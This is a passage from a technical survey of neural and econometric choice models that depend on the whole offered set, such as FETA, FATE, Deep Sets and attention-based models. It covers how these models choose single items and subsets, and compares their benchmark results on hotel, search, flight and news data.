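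The problem arises only when sets differ in size. If every set has ten items, a share of one tenth always means a single copy, so the average contains enough information. Giving U′ the number of items as an extra input solves the problem. So does leaving x out of its own average, because when x is the first 1, the average is taken over {2} in one case and {1, 2, 2} in the other. FETA already leaves x out, so it can do this task with a U₁(x, y) that is −1 if y is a copy of x and 0 otherwise.

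Another solution is to add up the embeddings without dividing. Let the embedding φ be 10 for item 1 and 100 for item 2. The sum is 110 for {1, 2} and 220 for {1, 1, 2, 2}, and as long as there are at most nine copies of each item, the digits show how many there are. The average is 55 in both cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, prove more generally that if the items are countable and the collections have a maximum size, some embedding gives every collection a different sum. An average retains only the proportions of the items, and a maximum retains at most which items are present, so a maximum cannot distinguish {1, 2} from {1, 1, 2}. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) points out that no choice of embedding lets either one keep the information it loses. Sums also need a suitable embedding, because adding up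 the raw numbers gives the same total for {1, 4} and {2, 3}.

The FATE proof resembles a theorem about sums that Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) prove in *Deep Sets*. They consider functions that return one output for a whole set and ignore the order of its items. For countable items, they prove that every such function has the form ρ(Σ φ(x)), where φ gives each item's embedding and ρ is a function applied to the sum. Their proof gives item number c the embedding 4^(−c), so each item has its own digit when the sum is written in base 4. For sets of real numbers with a fixed size M, they use the sums of x, x², and so on up to x^M. For example, if two numbers add up to 7 and their squares add up to 25, the numbers must be 3 and 4.

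Choosing an item requires one output per item, not one per set. Zaheer and colleagues start from an ordinary neural network layer that takes one number per item and returns one number per item. For ten items, it has 100 weights. They prove that the layer is permutation equivariant only if all the weights on an item's own number are equal and all the weights on the other items' numbers are equal, so that

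output for x = σ(λ × x + γ × Σ y),

where σ is a fixed non-linear function and the sum runs over the whole set. Only two weights, λ and γ, remain. Each item again meets the others through one total, as in FATE, but stacking several layers lets the later totals depend on the earlier ones. Zaheer and colleagues used such layers to detect outliers in sets, which is the odd-one-out task. Choice researchers still use them. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) trains them to approximate the choice probabilities of models in which the random parts of the items' scores are correlated.

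Sums grow with the set, so a network trained on small sets may have to handle totals larger than any in its training data. This caused little trouble in one of Zaheer and colleagues' experiments, where the task was to add up the digits in a set. Networks trained on at most ten digits still did well on much larger sets, and much better than networks that read the digits as a sequence. With images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell to about 60% for sets of 50, but about 1% of single digits are misread, which alone would make the answer wrong for 40% of those sets. However, the task favours sums because the answer is itself a sum.

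Whether a choice model should average or sum the item embeddings depends on if proportions or counts matter. Xu, Hu and colleagues note that averaging can work as well as summing when items have varied features and rarely repeat, which is true of most hotels and wines. Sums can represent more because the network can calculate averages from them. If one number in each embedding is always 1, those numbers add up to the size of the set, and the network can divide the other sums by it.

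### Several scores and a reference point

FATE leaves it to training to discover how the summary should affect each item. Rosenfeld and colleagues build in assumptions from psychology and economics. Their model, set-dependent aggregation, starts with several per-item scores f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and combines them as

U(x, Q) = Σ wᵢ(Q) × μ(fᵢ(x) − rᵢ(Q)).

Here rᵢ(Q) is a reference point, the level with which people compare score i in this set. The function μ is an S-shaped curve that is steeper for losses than for gains, so falling short of the reference point hurts more than exceeding it by the same amount helps. The weights wᵢ(Q) can also change with the set. Neural networks compute the weights and reference points from the scores of all the items in the set.

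A simplified version already produces reversals. Suppose each television has one score for price and one for picture quality, the reference point is the average in the set, losses count double, and both weights are always 1. Televisions a, b, c and d score (6, 4), (4, 6), (8, 2) and (2, 8), with the price score first:

| Offered set | Reference point | a | b | Third television |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
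| a, b | (5, 5) | −1 | −1 | – |
| a, b, c | (6, 4) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| a, b, d | (4, 6) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

In the second row, a matches the reference point. Television b gains 2 on picture quality but loses 2 on price, which counts as −4, so its total is −2. The middle television has the highest total each time, which is the compromise effect. The rule also produces an attraction effect. Adding a television that scores (6, 2), which is no better than a on price and worse on picture quality, breaks the tie between a and b in a's favour, by 0.67 to −0.67.

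Combining several fixed scores is an idea from economists who describe a person as having several "selves". One self might score options only by price and another only by picture quality. In a mixed logit, one self drawn at random makes the decision, so regularity holds. In a multi-self model, all the selves contribute to every decision, and how their scores combine can depend on the set. According to Pfannschmidt and colleagues, the economists Ambrus and Rozen showed that a collection of fixed scores, suitably combined, can model any choice function.

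Rosenfeld and colleagues turn this into a theorem about prediction errors. An offered set violates the contraction condition if the person rejects an item in it that they pick from a larger set. On sets without violations, the best aggregation model does at least as well as the best single per-item score. Violating sets can be grouped into regions, and within each region the model does at least as well as the best per-item score for that region. Any violating sets left outside the regions count as errors. The theorem allows at most one region for every five scores after the first, so 51 scores allow ten regions. With enough sufficiently flexible scores, the model can represent any choice function.

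That may require a very large number of scores. A set belongs to a region only if some score function ranks everything in the set above everything outside it. If there are no ties, the sets in a region are the top item, the top two, the top three and so on, so with a catalogue of 20 items a region contains at most 20 sets, and only one of each size. There are 184,756 sets of ten items. If all of them violated the contraction condition, each would need its own region under the theorem, and the model would need about 924,000 scores. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that full generality may take an intractable number of parameters, and include the reference point and the loss-averse curve to limit overfitting.

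They also prove a limit on how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data, which the FATE theorem does not provide. For linear item scores, this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The limit is looser when the weights or the reference points change more sharply with the set. A model whose output changes with small differences between sets can represent more choice functions, but it needs more data.

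### A separate summary for each item

A model with one summary for the whole set compares Coke and 7-Up with the same average, although Coke competes mainly with Pepsi. Attention, the mechanism behind the transformer networks used in language models, gives each item its own summary of the set. *Transformer Choice Net* (Wang, Li and Talluri, 2023) uses attention to model choice.

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from the features of each item, called the query q, the key k and the value v. Multiplying the query of x by the key of y, number by number, and adding up the products gives q(x)·k(y), which determines how much y counts in the summary for x. The layer converts these numbers into weights with the same formula as the logit:

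weight of y for x = exp(q(x)·k(y)) / Σ exp(q(x)·k(u)),

where the sum runs over every item u in Q. This step is called softmax. The summary for x is then the average of all the values, weighted in this way.

Suppose the exponential is 9 for two drinks of the same kind and 1 otherwise, and the offered set is Pepsi, Coke and 7-Up. The summary for Coke gives a weight of 9/19 to each cola and 1/19 to 7-Up, so it mainly describes the colas. The summary for 7-Up gives 9/11 to 7-Up and 1/11 to each cola. If all the exponentials were equal, Coke and 7-Up would have the same summary, the plain average that FATE uses.

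Transformer Choice Net stacks several attention layers, with small networks between them that process each item separately. The last network turns each item's numbers into a score, and a logit model turns the scores into probabilities. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue, and the model can score new products from their features. When a customer buys several things in a row, another attention layer lets the whole original set, including the items already in the basket, affect the scores of the remaining items.

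Wang and colleagues prove that their model can represent any choice probabilities on a finite catalogue. They describe FATE and set-dependent aggregation as capturing interactions on a coarser scale. That describes the summaries fairly, but FATE also has a universality theorem, so the models differ in which patterns they learn easily. Attention shares FATE's problem with copies. Doubling every item doubles the numerator and denominator of each weighted average, so attention cannot distinguish {1, 2} from {1, 1, 2, 2} without extra information about the size of the set.

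Computing a separate summary for each item also takes more computation. Each attention layer needs a weight for every ordered pair of items, which is a million weights for a set of 1,000. Each weight takes only a short calculation, though, whereas FETA runs a whole network for each pair.

The softmax step is the reason for this extra computation. Ko and Li (2023), in *Modeling Choice via Self-Attention*, leave it out and identify each item only by its label. They show that a single attention unit is then equivalent to the smaller version of Seshadri and colleagues' model, in which two short lists of numbers per item determine the pushes and pulls. Because the pushes and pulls are products of these lists, one can add up the second lists over the whole set, then multiply the total by x's first list. One sum for the whole set therefore replaces the separate summaries, and the amount of computation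 is again proportional to the number of items.

Short lists also reduce the amount of data needed. Ko and Li prove that the number of purchases needed to accurately estimate a full table of the effects m products have on each other grows with m², so twice as many products require four times the data. With lists of a fixed length, a number only slightly more than proportional to m is enough for the training objective to have a local optimum close to the true values, though training isn't guaranteed to find it. *Near-Optimal Real-Time Personalization with Simple Transformers* (2025) shows that a single attention layer can represent the full table too.

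### What the summaries hide

Wang and colleagues suggest that the number of attention layers controls the interaction order, with one layer for effects of single items, two for pairs, and so on. Zhang and colleagues disagree, arguing that transformer choice models, like FATE, mix interactions of all orders. They are right about softmax, because its denominator contains every item in the set. Adding any other drink changes Pepsi's weight in Coke's summary by an amount that depends on which drinks are already there, so even one layer contains interactions of every order. FATE also mixes orders when U′ applies a non-linear function to the average. DeepHalo, Zhang and colleagues' own model, keeps the orders separate partly by omitting softmax.

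Attention weights show which items count most in each summary, so they may seem to offer an explanation. Wang and colleagues inspected them in a model trained on purchases from a bakery. When lemonade was on offer, it had very high weights in the summaries for two cakes. The researchers found this sensible because a drink among cakes could change the choice. When the model scored a coffee for a customer who had already bought something, the weight on a second coffee was twice the weight on a pie. The researchers explained that people rarely buy two coffees but often have coffee with pie.

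If that explanation is correct, the coffee in the basket makes another coffee less likely, and the pie makes it more likely. Yet both items have positive weights, because softmax weights always are. The direction of the effect depends on the values and the later layers, so one cannot tell from the weights alone whether two products compete or go together. That requires removing an item from the set and comparing the model's predictions with and without it.

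Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Consideration Circuits*, use attention in a way that is easier to follow, with a network of ordinary logits. In the simplest version, several logits with different taste coefficients each calculate choice probabilities for the items on offer. Each also produces a summary of the set, which is the average of the items' features weighted by those probabilities. A final logit scores the summaries to set the weight on each of the first logits, and the prediction is the weighted average of their choice probabilities. With fixed weights, this would be a mixed logit. Because the weights depend on the summaries, which change with the set, the model can violate regularity.

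In their example, logit A favours item 1 and logit B favours item 2, and each item has a 50% share. They then add a decoy that is worse than item 2. A gives the decoy a probability of about 12%, which shifts A's summary and lowers A's score in the final logit. B's summary hardly changes. The final logit therefore moves weight from A to B, and item 2's share rises to 60%. Each of these steps is visible in the model's numbers, but shoppers may not go through the same steps.

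More stages make some choices much easier to represent. Suppose an item loses to each of two others in pairs but wins when all three are offered. To reproduce this with a small error probability ε, a two-stage circuit needs taste weights roughly 1/ε times as large as a three-stage circuit does, or about 100 times as large for an error of 1%.

But adding stages does not help if an item's features lie exactly between those of other items on offer. For points at 0, 4 and 5, a logit whose score is proportional to position always gives either 0 or 5 at least as high a probability as 4. Every logit in the first stage therefore gives 4 a probability of at most one half, and so does any weighted average of them. The circuit cannot reliably choose 4, the medoid, from the positions alone unless another network transforms the features first. Xiao and Jia also test their circuits as the last step after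 such networks, including DeepHalo and Transformer Choice Net.

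## Turning scores into a chosen subset

Models such as FETA and FATE give each item a score that depends on the whole set. To choose a single item, it is enough to take the one with the highest score. Choosing a subset requires a further rule, which must also determine how many items to take. There are also many more possible choices. A customer who takes exactly one of ten drinks has ten options, but a customer who can take any number has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, because each drink is either taken or not, and taking none doesn't count. For 30 drinks, the number is over a billion.

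### A separate decision for each item

Pfannschmidt and colleagues treat each item as a separate yes-or-no decision. They convert the set-dependent score of x into a probability of including it:

p(x in C | Q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U(x, Q))).

A score of 0 gives an item an inclusion probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Given the scores, the decisions to include each item are independent. If two items have inclusion probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the probability of choosing only the first is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Strictly, one should rescale these products, because they also give the empty set some probability (here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14).

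The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the person's decision on each item. If the person chose only the first item, the loss is −log(0.8) − log(0.7) = 0.58. This loss leaves out the rescaling, so each item is a separate problem once the model has computed its score.

To predict a subset, the model takes every item whose score reaches a threshold. The researchers tune this threshold on validation data, which are choices held back from training, to get the highest F1. This measure compares the predicted subset P with the true choice C:

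F1 = 2 × |C ∩ P| / (|C| + |P|),

where |C ∩ P| is the number of items in both. Suppose a customer chose tea and coffee, and the model's probabilities are 0.8 for tea, 0.4 for coffee, 0.3 for juice and 0.1 for lemonade:

| Threshold | Predicted subset | F1 | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Tea | 0.67 | No |
| 0.35 | Tea, coffee | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | Tea, coffee, juice | 0.8 | No |
| 0.05 | All four | 0.67 | No |

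Exact match is a harsh measure because it gives the third prediction the same mark as a prediction of juice and lemonade, which shares no items with the true choice. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each of 30 items right, it gets the whole subset right only 21% of the time. Counting the items that the model gets right is too lenient. When people choose 3 items out of 30, a model that never chooses anything gets 90% of the items right, but its F1 is zero.

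The best threshold for F1 is usually below 0.5. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove that it equals half the best achievable F1 if the probabilities are accurate. When a single F1 is computed over a large batch, including one more item with probability s adds, on average, 2s to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. So if the best achievable F1 is 0.7, the threshold is 0.35. Pfannschmidt and colleagues instead average F1 over offered sets, so the rule is only a guide for their case.

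Lipton and colleagues also prove that a model giving every item the same probability gets its highest F1 by choosing everything. If people choose half of the items, choosing everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without that baseline.

Tuning the threshold can raise F1 considerably. On an artificial dataset in *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), the best achievable F1 was 67.5%. No classifier got above 58.0% without tuning, but two reached the optimum with it. A third, logistic regression, reached only 56.5% even with tuning, because moving the threshold cannot correct the order of the scores.

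### When the decisions depend on each other

Suppose everyone in two groups of diners orders salad. In group 1, half the diners add pizza and the other half add pasta. In group 2, half add both and the other half add neither. In both groups the inclusion probabilities are 1 for salad and 0.5 for each of the others, so independent inclusion cannot tell the groups apart. It gives each of the four possible orders a probability of 25%. The best predictions, however, are different:

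| Predicted order | Group 1: exact match | Group 1: average F1 | Group 2: exact match | Group 2: average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salad | 0% | 0.67 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Salad, pizza | 50% | 0.75 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Salad, pizza, pasta | 0% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.75 |

Unlike exact match, F1 gives partial credit for a partly correct subset, so a prediction that combines several likely subsets can score higher than any one of them. In group 1, the prediction with the highest F1 is an order that nobody places.

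Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, study this problem for programs that assign several labels at once. They show that including every label with a probability above 50% can give an expected F1 up to 0.5 below the best possible. They also give a method that always finds the subset with the best expected F1, using a number of probabilities that grows with the square of the number of labels rather than one for every subset. In their experiments, it did not consistently beat simpler methods because it has more quantities to estimate.

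Deciding on each item independently can produce the right subset if the offered set fully determines the choice. In the knapsack problem, for example, a set-dependent score can be high for exactly the items in the best load. Independent decisions become a problem when several subsets are possible for the same offered set, either because people choose differently or because two subsets are equally good.

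### Two identical items

Identical items are the clearest example of equally good subsets. Suppose a hotel site lists the same room twice and the traveller wants one room. A permutation-equivariant model must give both listings the same score, because swapping them swaps their scores but leaves the input, and therefore the output, unchanged. A threshold then selects both listings or neither. Random selection doesn't help much, because including each listing independently with probability p selects exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

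Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* that this holds for every permutation-equivariant model. They argue that near-duplicates are a problem too. Most neural networks are continuous functions, so two almost identical rooms get almost identical scores, and the threshold can separate them only if it falls in the small gap between those scores. Different products can also be duplicates in the model's input if their recorded features are the same. This problem will often arise in search engines designed to return varied results.

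When choosing a single item, a tie between identical copies is harmless, because either copy will do and one can be picked at random. For subsets, researchers have proposed a weaker condition than permutation equivariance, which lets equal inputs have different outputs as long as it doesn't matter which copy gets which. Sorting the items satisfies this condition, because it puts one of the copies first. But *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) notes that most operations for processing sets satisfy strict permutation equivariance, so they cannot break ties.

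Another remedy is to add an input that makes the copies different. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) develops this approach for equivariant networks in general. A choice model could attach a random number to each item. With binary cross-entropy, the random numbers alone would not help, because the traveller's pick is unrelated to them and the best-fitting probability would still be 50% for each copy. One would also have to relabel the training data so that, say, the copy with the larger number always counts as the chosen one.

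### Choosing one item after another

A model can avoid the problem by picking one item at a time. It draws the first item with a logit, rescores the remaining items given what is already in the basket, and repeats until it draws a "stop" option. The two hotel listings start with equal scores, but once one is in the basket, the model can give the other a low score. Transformer Choice Net works this way when a customer buys several things.

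The drawback is that most data record which items are in a basket but not the order in which they were added. The probability of the basket {a, b} is the probability of picking a and then b, plus that of picking b and then a. For a basket of five items, this sum has 120 terms, one for each possible order. Classifier chains, which Waegeman and colleagues mention, avoid the sum by deciding on the items in a fixed order, but the result may depend on that order, which is usually arbitrary.

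An early pick can also rule out the best subset. In the knapsack example with a limit of 10, item a has the highest value, but taking it first leaves no room for b and c, which are worth more together. The first score must therefore reflect which combinations are possible.

### Scoring whole subsets

One can instead give every subset its own score and apply the logit formula to subsets. Aarts, Shmoys and Coy (2023), in *An Interpretable Determinantal Choice Model for Subset Selection*, explain that most such models use a score of the form

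V(C) = Σ v(x) + W(C),

where the sum runs over the items in C, and W(C) is a correction for the combination. A toothbrush and toothpaste may be worth more together than separately, while an electric toothbrush and an ordinary one may be worth less. If every correction is zero and the empty set has a score of zero, the model is the same as independent inclusion.

The main obstacle is the number of possible subsets, and one solution is to limit their size. For example, thirty items form only 465 subsets of size one or two. *Modern column generation for estimating single- and multi-purchase ranked list choice models* (2026) describes a model with this limit, based on data from a Chinese retailer where fewer than 3% of customers bought more than two products.

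*A Discrete Choice Model for Subset Selection* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) instead limits the number of corrections. *Multi-Purchase Behavior* (Tulabandhula, Sinha and Patidar, 2020) describes this model as first drawing the size of the subset and then using a logit to choose among the subsets of that size. The correction W(C) is zero for most subsets, so their score is the sum of their items' utilities. Suppose a customer buys two of three items (a toothbrush, toothpaste and a pencil) with equal utilities. Without corrections, each pair has a probability of one third. Adding a correction of 2.08 to the score of the toothbrush and toothpaste multiplies the exponential of that score by 8, which raises the pair's probability to 8/10.

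The corrections go to the subsets that appear most often in the data. Those data include purchases from a bakery, Walmart and Instacart baskets, and music genres on Last.fm. Tulabandhula and colleagues refitted the model to eight of the datasets, after splitting larger baskets into pieces of at most two items. These are the results for 1,075 Walmart products (log-likelihoods closer to zero are better):

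| Corrections | Log-likelihood, training data | Log-likelihood, test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −168,250 | −42,494 |
| 23 | −142,794 | −35,985 |
| 476 | −135,825 | −34,871 |
| 1,190 | −131,954 | −35,018 |
| 2,381 | −125,531 | −48,916 |

Just 23 corrections achieve 85% of the largest improvement on the test data. Correcting every combination seen in training makes the model overfit so badly that it does worse than with no corrections. On the bakery data, 12 corrections give the best result.

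Tulabandhula and colleagues prefer their own model, which has a term for every pair of items, and report that it fits best on seven of the eight datasets. Some of these results look too good. On the Instacart data, the log-likelihood per basket is about a third better on the test data than on the training data, although it is usually slightly worse. Perhaps the test score omits pairs that never occur in training. On the bakery data, which show no such gap, their model and the one with 12 corrections are nearly tied, at −19,281 and −19,289.

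The correction W(C) for a combination depends only on the items a person takes, not on those left behind, so it doesn't make the scores set-dependent. In the model of Benson and colleagues, the ratio between the probabilities of two subsets of equal size is the same in every offered set that contains both. When customers buy one item, the model is an ordinary logit, so it cannot reproduce the attraction effect, in which a decoy shifts choices even though hardly anyone chooses it. The model also has a separate utility for each item, so it suits settings where the same few offered sets keep recurring, and it can't score a new product.

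Aarts and colleagues compute the correction from the items' features, so that every subset has one. For two items with similarity s, between 0 and 1, it is log(1 − s²). Suppose the exponential of v is 4 for each item:

| Similarity | Neither | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 16% | 16% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 0% |

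When no items are similar, the model includes each one independently. When all items are identical, it becomes a multinomial logit with an option to choose nothing. It therefore never picks two copies of the same room, even though it treats the copies equally, because it draws one subset rather than deciding on each copy separately. But its corrections for similarity can only reduce a combination's appeal, so it cannot make a toothbrush and toothpaste more attractive together.

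In simulations with sets of 15 items, this model did at least as well as both independent inclusion and the multinomial logit, no matter how strongly the items excluded each other. The researchers also predicted which of several overlapping radio messages a receiver picks up, but the correlation between predictions and outcomes was only 0.25.

### Several utilities for each item

*Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings* (Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier, 2020) chooses a subset without using a threshold. A neural network maps each item to several utilities, and the model chooses the Pareto front, the items that no other item dominates on these utilities. With a single utility, this rule picks the highest-scoring item and any that tie with it.

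Two utilities per item are enough to produce reversals. Let a have utilities (3, 1) and b have (1, 3). Neither dominates the other, so the model chooses both from {a, b}. Adding c with (2, 4), which dominates only b, changes the choice to a and c. Adding d with (4, 2) instead of c, which dominates only a, changes the choice to b and d. The model therefore chooses a without b from one set and b without a from another, which no threshold on a per-item score can do.

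The training loss has two main parts. The first penalizes the network if any item dominates or nearly dominates a chosen item. The second penalizes it for each rejected item that no other item beats by at least 1 on every utility. If both parts are zero, the model reproduces the observed choice. Two other terms keep similar items close together and the utilities near zero.

The researchers tested the model on 14 artificial problems with two utilities per item and ten items in every set. They averaged the share of chosen items that the model included and the share of rejected items that it left out. Including items at random scores 50% on this measure. The model scored higher than that on every problem and over 90% on five. But the correct subsets were the undominated items on some hidden objectives, so these tests show that the model can learn such a rule and don't show whether people follow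 one.

The rule always satisfies the contraction condition. If nothing in a large set dominates x, then nothing in a smaller set taken from it does either, so the model still chooses x. It therefore cannot solve the knapsack problem, where b belongs to the best load only while c is available. It also cannot produce an attraction effect. If the model rejects the decoy, some other item dominates it, and that item also dominates everything the decoy dominates. Adding the decoy therefore does not change what the model chooses, so the model cannot fit a student who reverses between the two rescue problems.

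Dominance cannot represent the odd-one-out rule either, for a related reason. From two identical cats and a hammer, the model should choose only the hammer. The cats have identical utilities, so neither can dominate the other, and the hammer must dominate both. From one cat and two identical hammers, the model should choose only the cat, so the cat must dominate the hammer, which is impossible if the hammer dominates the cat. Replacing the second cat with a dog doesn't help, because the hammer must still be the only undominated item and must therefore dominate both animals.

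Computing the utilities from the whole offered set would remove both this limit and the guarantee of contraction. If the network is permutation equivariant, two copies of the same hotel room would still have equal utilities, so the model would choose both or neither.

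## How much set-aware models gain on benchmarks and real data

On benchmarks designed so that the right choice depends on the whole set, set-aware models do much better than models that score each item separately. On data from hotel bookings, web searches and news clicks, the gain is mostly small, and it is hard to tell how much of it comes from people reacting to the other options.

### Seventeen test problems

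Pfannschmidt and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in the 2021 version of their paper, testing FETA and FATE on ten single-choice and seven subset-choice problems. FETA compares items in pairs, and FATE compares each item with an average of the set. The artificial problems use sets of 10 items, or 30 in two cases, with 10,000 sets for training and 100,000 for testing. The real data are hotel searches on Expedia with 5 to 38 hotels each, web searches with 5 to 1,831 documents each, and a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi.

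The per-item baselines are the plain logit, a linear method trained on pairs, and a neural network called RankNet. RankNet is the most informative comparison because it can be as non-linear as the set-aware networks and differs from them mainly in that it scores each item without using the others. The researchers also tested nested and mixed logits, and the set-dependent aggregation model of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

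They split each dataset into training and test data in five different ways. Within each training part, an automatic search tried 100 combinations of settings, such as network size and learning rate, and kept the one that did best on held-out choices. The search never used the test data, so no model could score well just because it had been tuned to that data. They used the same procedure for every model, which took about 11,400 GPU hours in total.

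For subset choice, the score is F1, which is 1 for a perfect match:

| Problem | Choose everything | Best per-item score | FETA | FATE | Set-dependent aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits that occur once | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.963 | 0.973 | 0.942 |
| Most frequent digit | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.809 | 0.976 | 0.863 |
| Undominated points, 2 features | 0.232 | 0.612 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.805 |
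| Undominated points, 5 features | 0.775 | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.904 | 0.887 |
| Web search, 2007 | 0.421 | 0.453 | 0.477 | 0.470 | 0.441 |
| Web search, 2008 | 0.424 | 0.526 | 0.537 | 0.540 | 0.425 |
| Expedia hotels | 0.106 | 0.167 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.201 |

In the first problem, each set contains ten images of handwritten digits, and the model has to choose every digit that appears only once. A 7 is no more likely to be unique than a 3, so seeing one image alone doesn't help the model choose. All three per-item models had an F1 of 0.562, the same as choosing everything, while FATE had an F1 of 0.973 and found the exact subset in 85% of cases. The earlier version of the paper, also by Pfannschmidt and colleagues, gives the same F1 scores.

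Per-item scores do better at finding undominated points, because a point with high values on both features is rarely dominated. With five features, most points are undominated, so even choosing every point works fairly well and a set-aware model can gain less.

For single choice, the score is the percentage of sets in which the model picks the right item:

| Problem | Best per-item score | Best nested or mixed logit | FETA | FATE | Set-dependent aggregation |
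| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medoid | 53.1 | 4.9 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 83.9 |
| Largest contribution to area | 20.3 | 29.3 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 23.3 |
| Digit that occurs once | 17.0 | 65.1 | 97.2 | 95.4 | 85.8 |
| Most frequent digit | 28.9 | 28.2 | 90.8 | 66.9 | 51.3 |
| Film least like the reference film | 44.7 | 44.3 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 45.1 |
| Film most like the reference film | 17.9 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 9.9 |
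| Web search, 2007 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 33.4 | 28.8 | 4.7 |
| Web search, 2008 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 2.8 |
| Expedia hotels | 21.0 | 18.1 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 11.5 |
| Sushi | 27.2 | 28.1 | 29.5 | 32.2 | 27.0 |

RankNet scores each point without seeing the others, but it still finds the medoid, the point closest to all the others, in 53% of sets because the points come from a cube and those near its centre are often the medoid. The plain logit finds it in only 2% of sets, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because a linear score is always highest near the edge of the cube. FATE finds it in 88%, close to the 90% achieved by picking the point nearest the average, so it may have learned roughly that shortcut.

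In the second problem, the model has to find the point whose removal would most reduce the area that the set dominates. The answer depends on the gaps between neighbouring points, and only FETA and FATE had much success.

A nested logit can find the unique digit surprisingly often, 65% of the time, if each item can belong partly to several nests. Such a model lowers the scores of items in crowded nests, which is what this task requires.

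The set-aware models also differ in how easily they learn. On a simplified digit problem without images, Pfannschmidt and colleagues gave three models about 2,850 parameters each and a constant supply of new sets. FETA and set-dependent aggregation reached 100% accuracy within 100 training passes, while FATE stalled at just over 60%. FATE needed about twice as many parameters and up to 400 passes to solve the problem.

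### Hotels that people click on

The Expedia data contain 399,344 searches. In the subset problem, the model must predict which hotels the user clicked on or booked. FATE scores 0.198 and RankNet 0.167 in the 2021 version, and they score 0.197 and 0.164 in the earlier one.

FATE's higher F1 may come mostly from judging better how many hotels to select, rather than which ones people prefer. The 2021 version also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a chosen item scores higher than a rejected one and doesn't depend on the threshold. RankNet gets 0.716 and FATE 0.707, so RankNet ordered the hotels at least as well. The linear version of FETA, which ranks items the same way in all sets of equal size but can shift all their scores together, also beats RankNet on F1, with 0.179. In single choice, where no threshold is needed, FETA leads RankNet by half a point and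 FATE trails it. In the earlier version, however, FATE has the larger area, 0.737 against RankNet's 0.718.

The training procedure may also have hidden real set effects. The researchers cut the longer lists into random sets of ten. If somebody booked one hotel from a list of 30, a training example might contain that hotel and nine others, as if the person had chosen from those ten. This does no harm if choices obey IIA. But if an overpriced hotel on the list made the booked one look attractive, the overpriced hotel has only a 9 in 29 (31%) chance of appearing in any one sample. In the other samples, the model sees the choice without the hotel that influenced it.

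### Offered sets of a new size

A model trained on sets of ten may have to handle three items or thirty. To test this, Pfannschmidt and colleagues trained models on sets of ten points and tested them on sets of other sizes, from three points to more than twenty. Larger sets are harder to guess from, so they rescaled the accuracy:

normalized accuracy = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of items. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. An accuracy of 55% is worth 0.5 in a set of ten but only 0.1 in a set of two.

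On the medoid problem, FETA and RankNet improved as the sets grew. When many points fill the cube, the medoid is nearly always close to the centre, so the task depends less on the particular set. When the task was to find the point that contributes most to the area, every model got worse in larger sets, but FETA and FATE declined much more slowly than the rest.

The earlier version tested set sizes from 3 to 20 on the problem of finding the one digit that occurs once. FETA's accuracy hardly changed, but FATE's dropped suddenly above ten items. FATE could in principle avoid this drop, because the digit that occurs once has the smallest share of a set of any size, and an average can record shares. FATE had apparently learned a rule that worked only for the sizes it was trained on.

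Set-dependent aggregation seems to have failed in the same way on real data. It picked the right document in only 4.7% of the 2007 web searches, compared with 30.2% for the best per-item score, and it had the lowest accuracy on Expedia. Pfannschmidt and colleagues suspect that it learned how to combine scores in sets of ten and could not transfer this to longer lists. Yet it had the best F1 of any model at choosing a subset of the Expedia hotels, so set size can't fully explain its poor results.

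### Flights, hotels and news

Rosenfeld and colleagues got much better results from their own model. They used flight searches from the travel technology company Amadeus, hotel searches from Expedia and news recommendations from Outbrain. In each of ten trials they sampled 10,000 choices and used half for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. The conference version of the paper, from 2020, reports these accuracies for sets of at most 10 items (12 for news):

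| Model | Flights | Hotels | News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set-dependent aggregation, extended | 45.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Set-dependent aggregation, basic | 45.3% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Deep Sets | 40.4% | 29.9% | 37.5% |
| SVMRank (per-item) | 40.3% | 31.3% | 37.7% |
| Plain logit (per-item) | 38.4% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| RankNet (per-item) | 37.4% | 23.8% | 35.3% |
| Mixed logit | 38.0% | 27.3% | 37.7% |
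| Price or quality alone | 36.4% | 17.9% | 24.2% |

The extended model represents each item score and each reference point by several numbers instead of one. On flights, it beats the plain logit by 7.0 percentage points and the best per-item score by 5.1. On hotels, it beats the plain logit by 1.4 points but SVMRank by only 0.2, which is about five choices in each test set of 2,500. On news, it beats the plain logit, the best of the other models, by 0.3 points.

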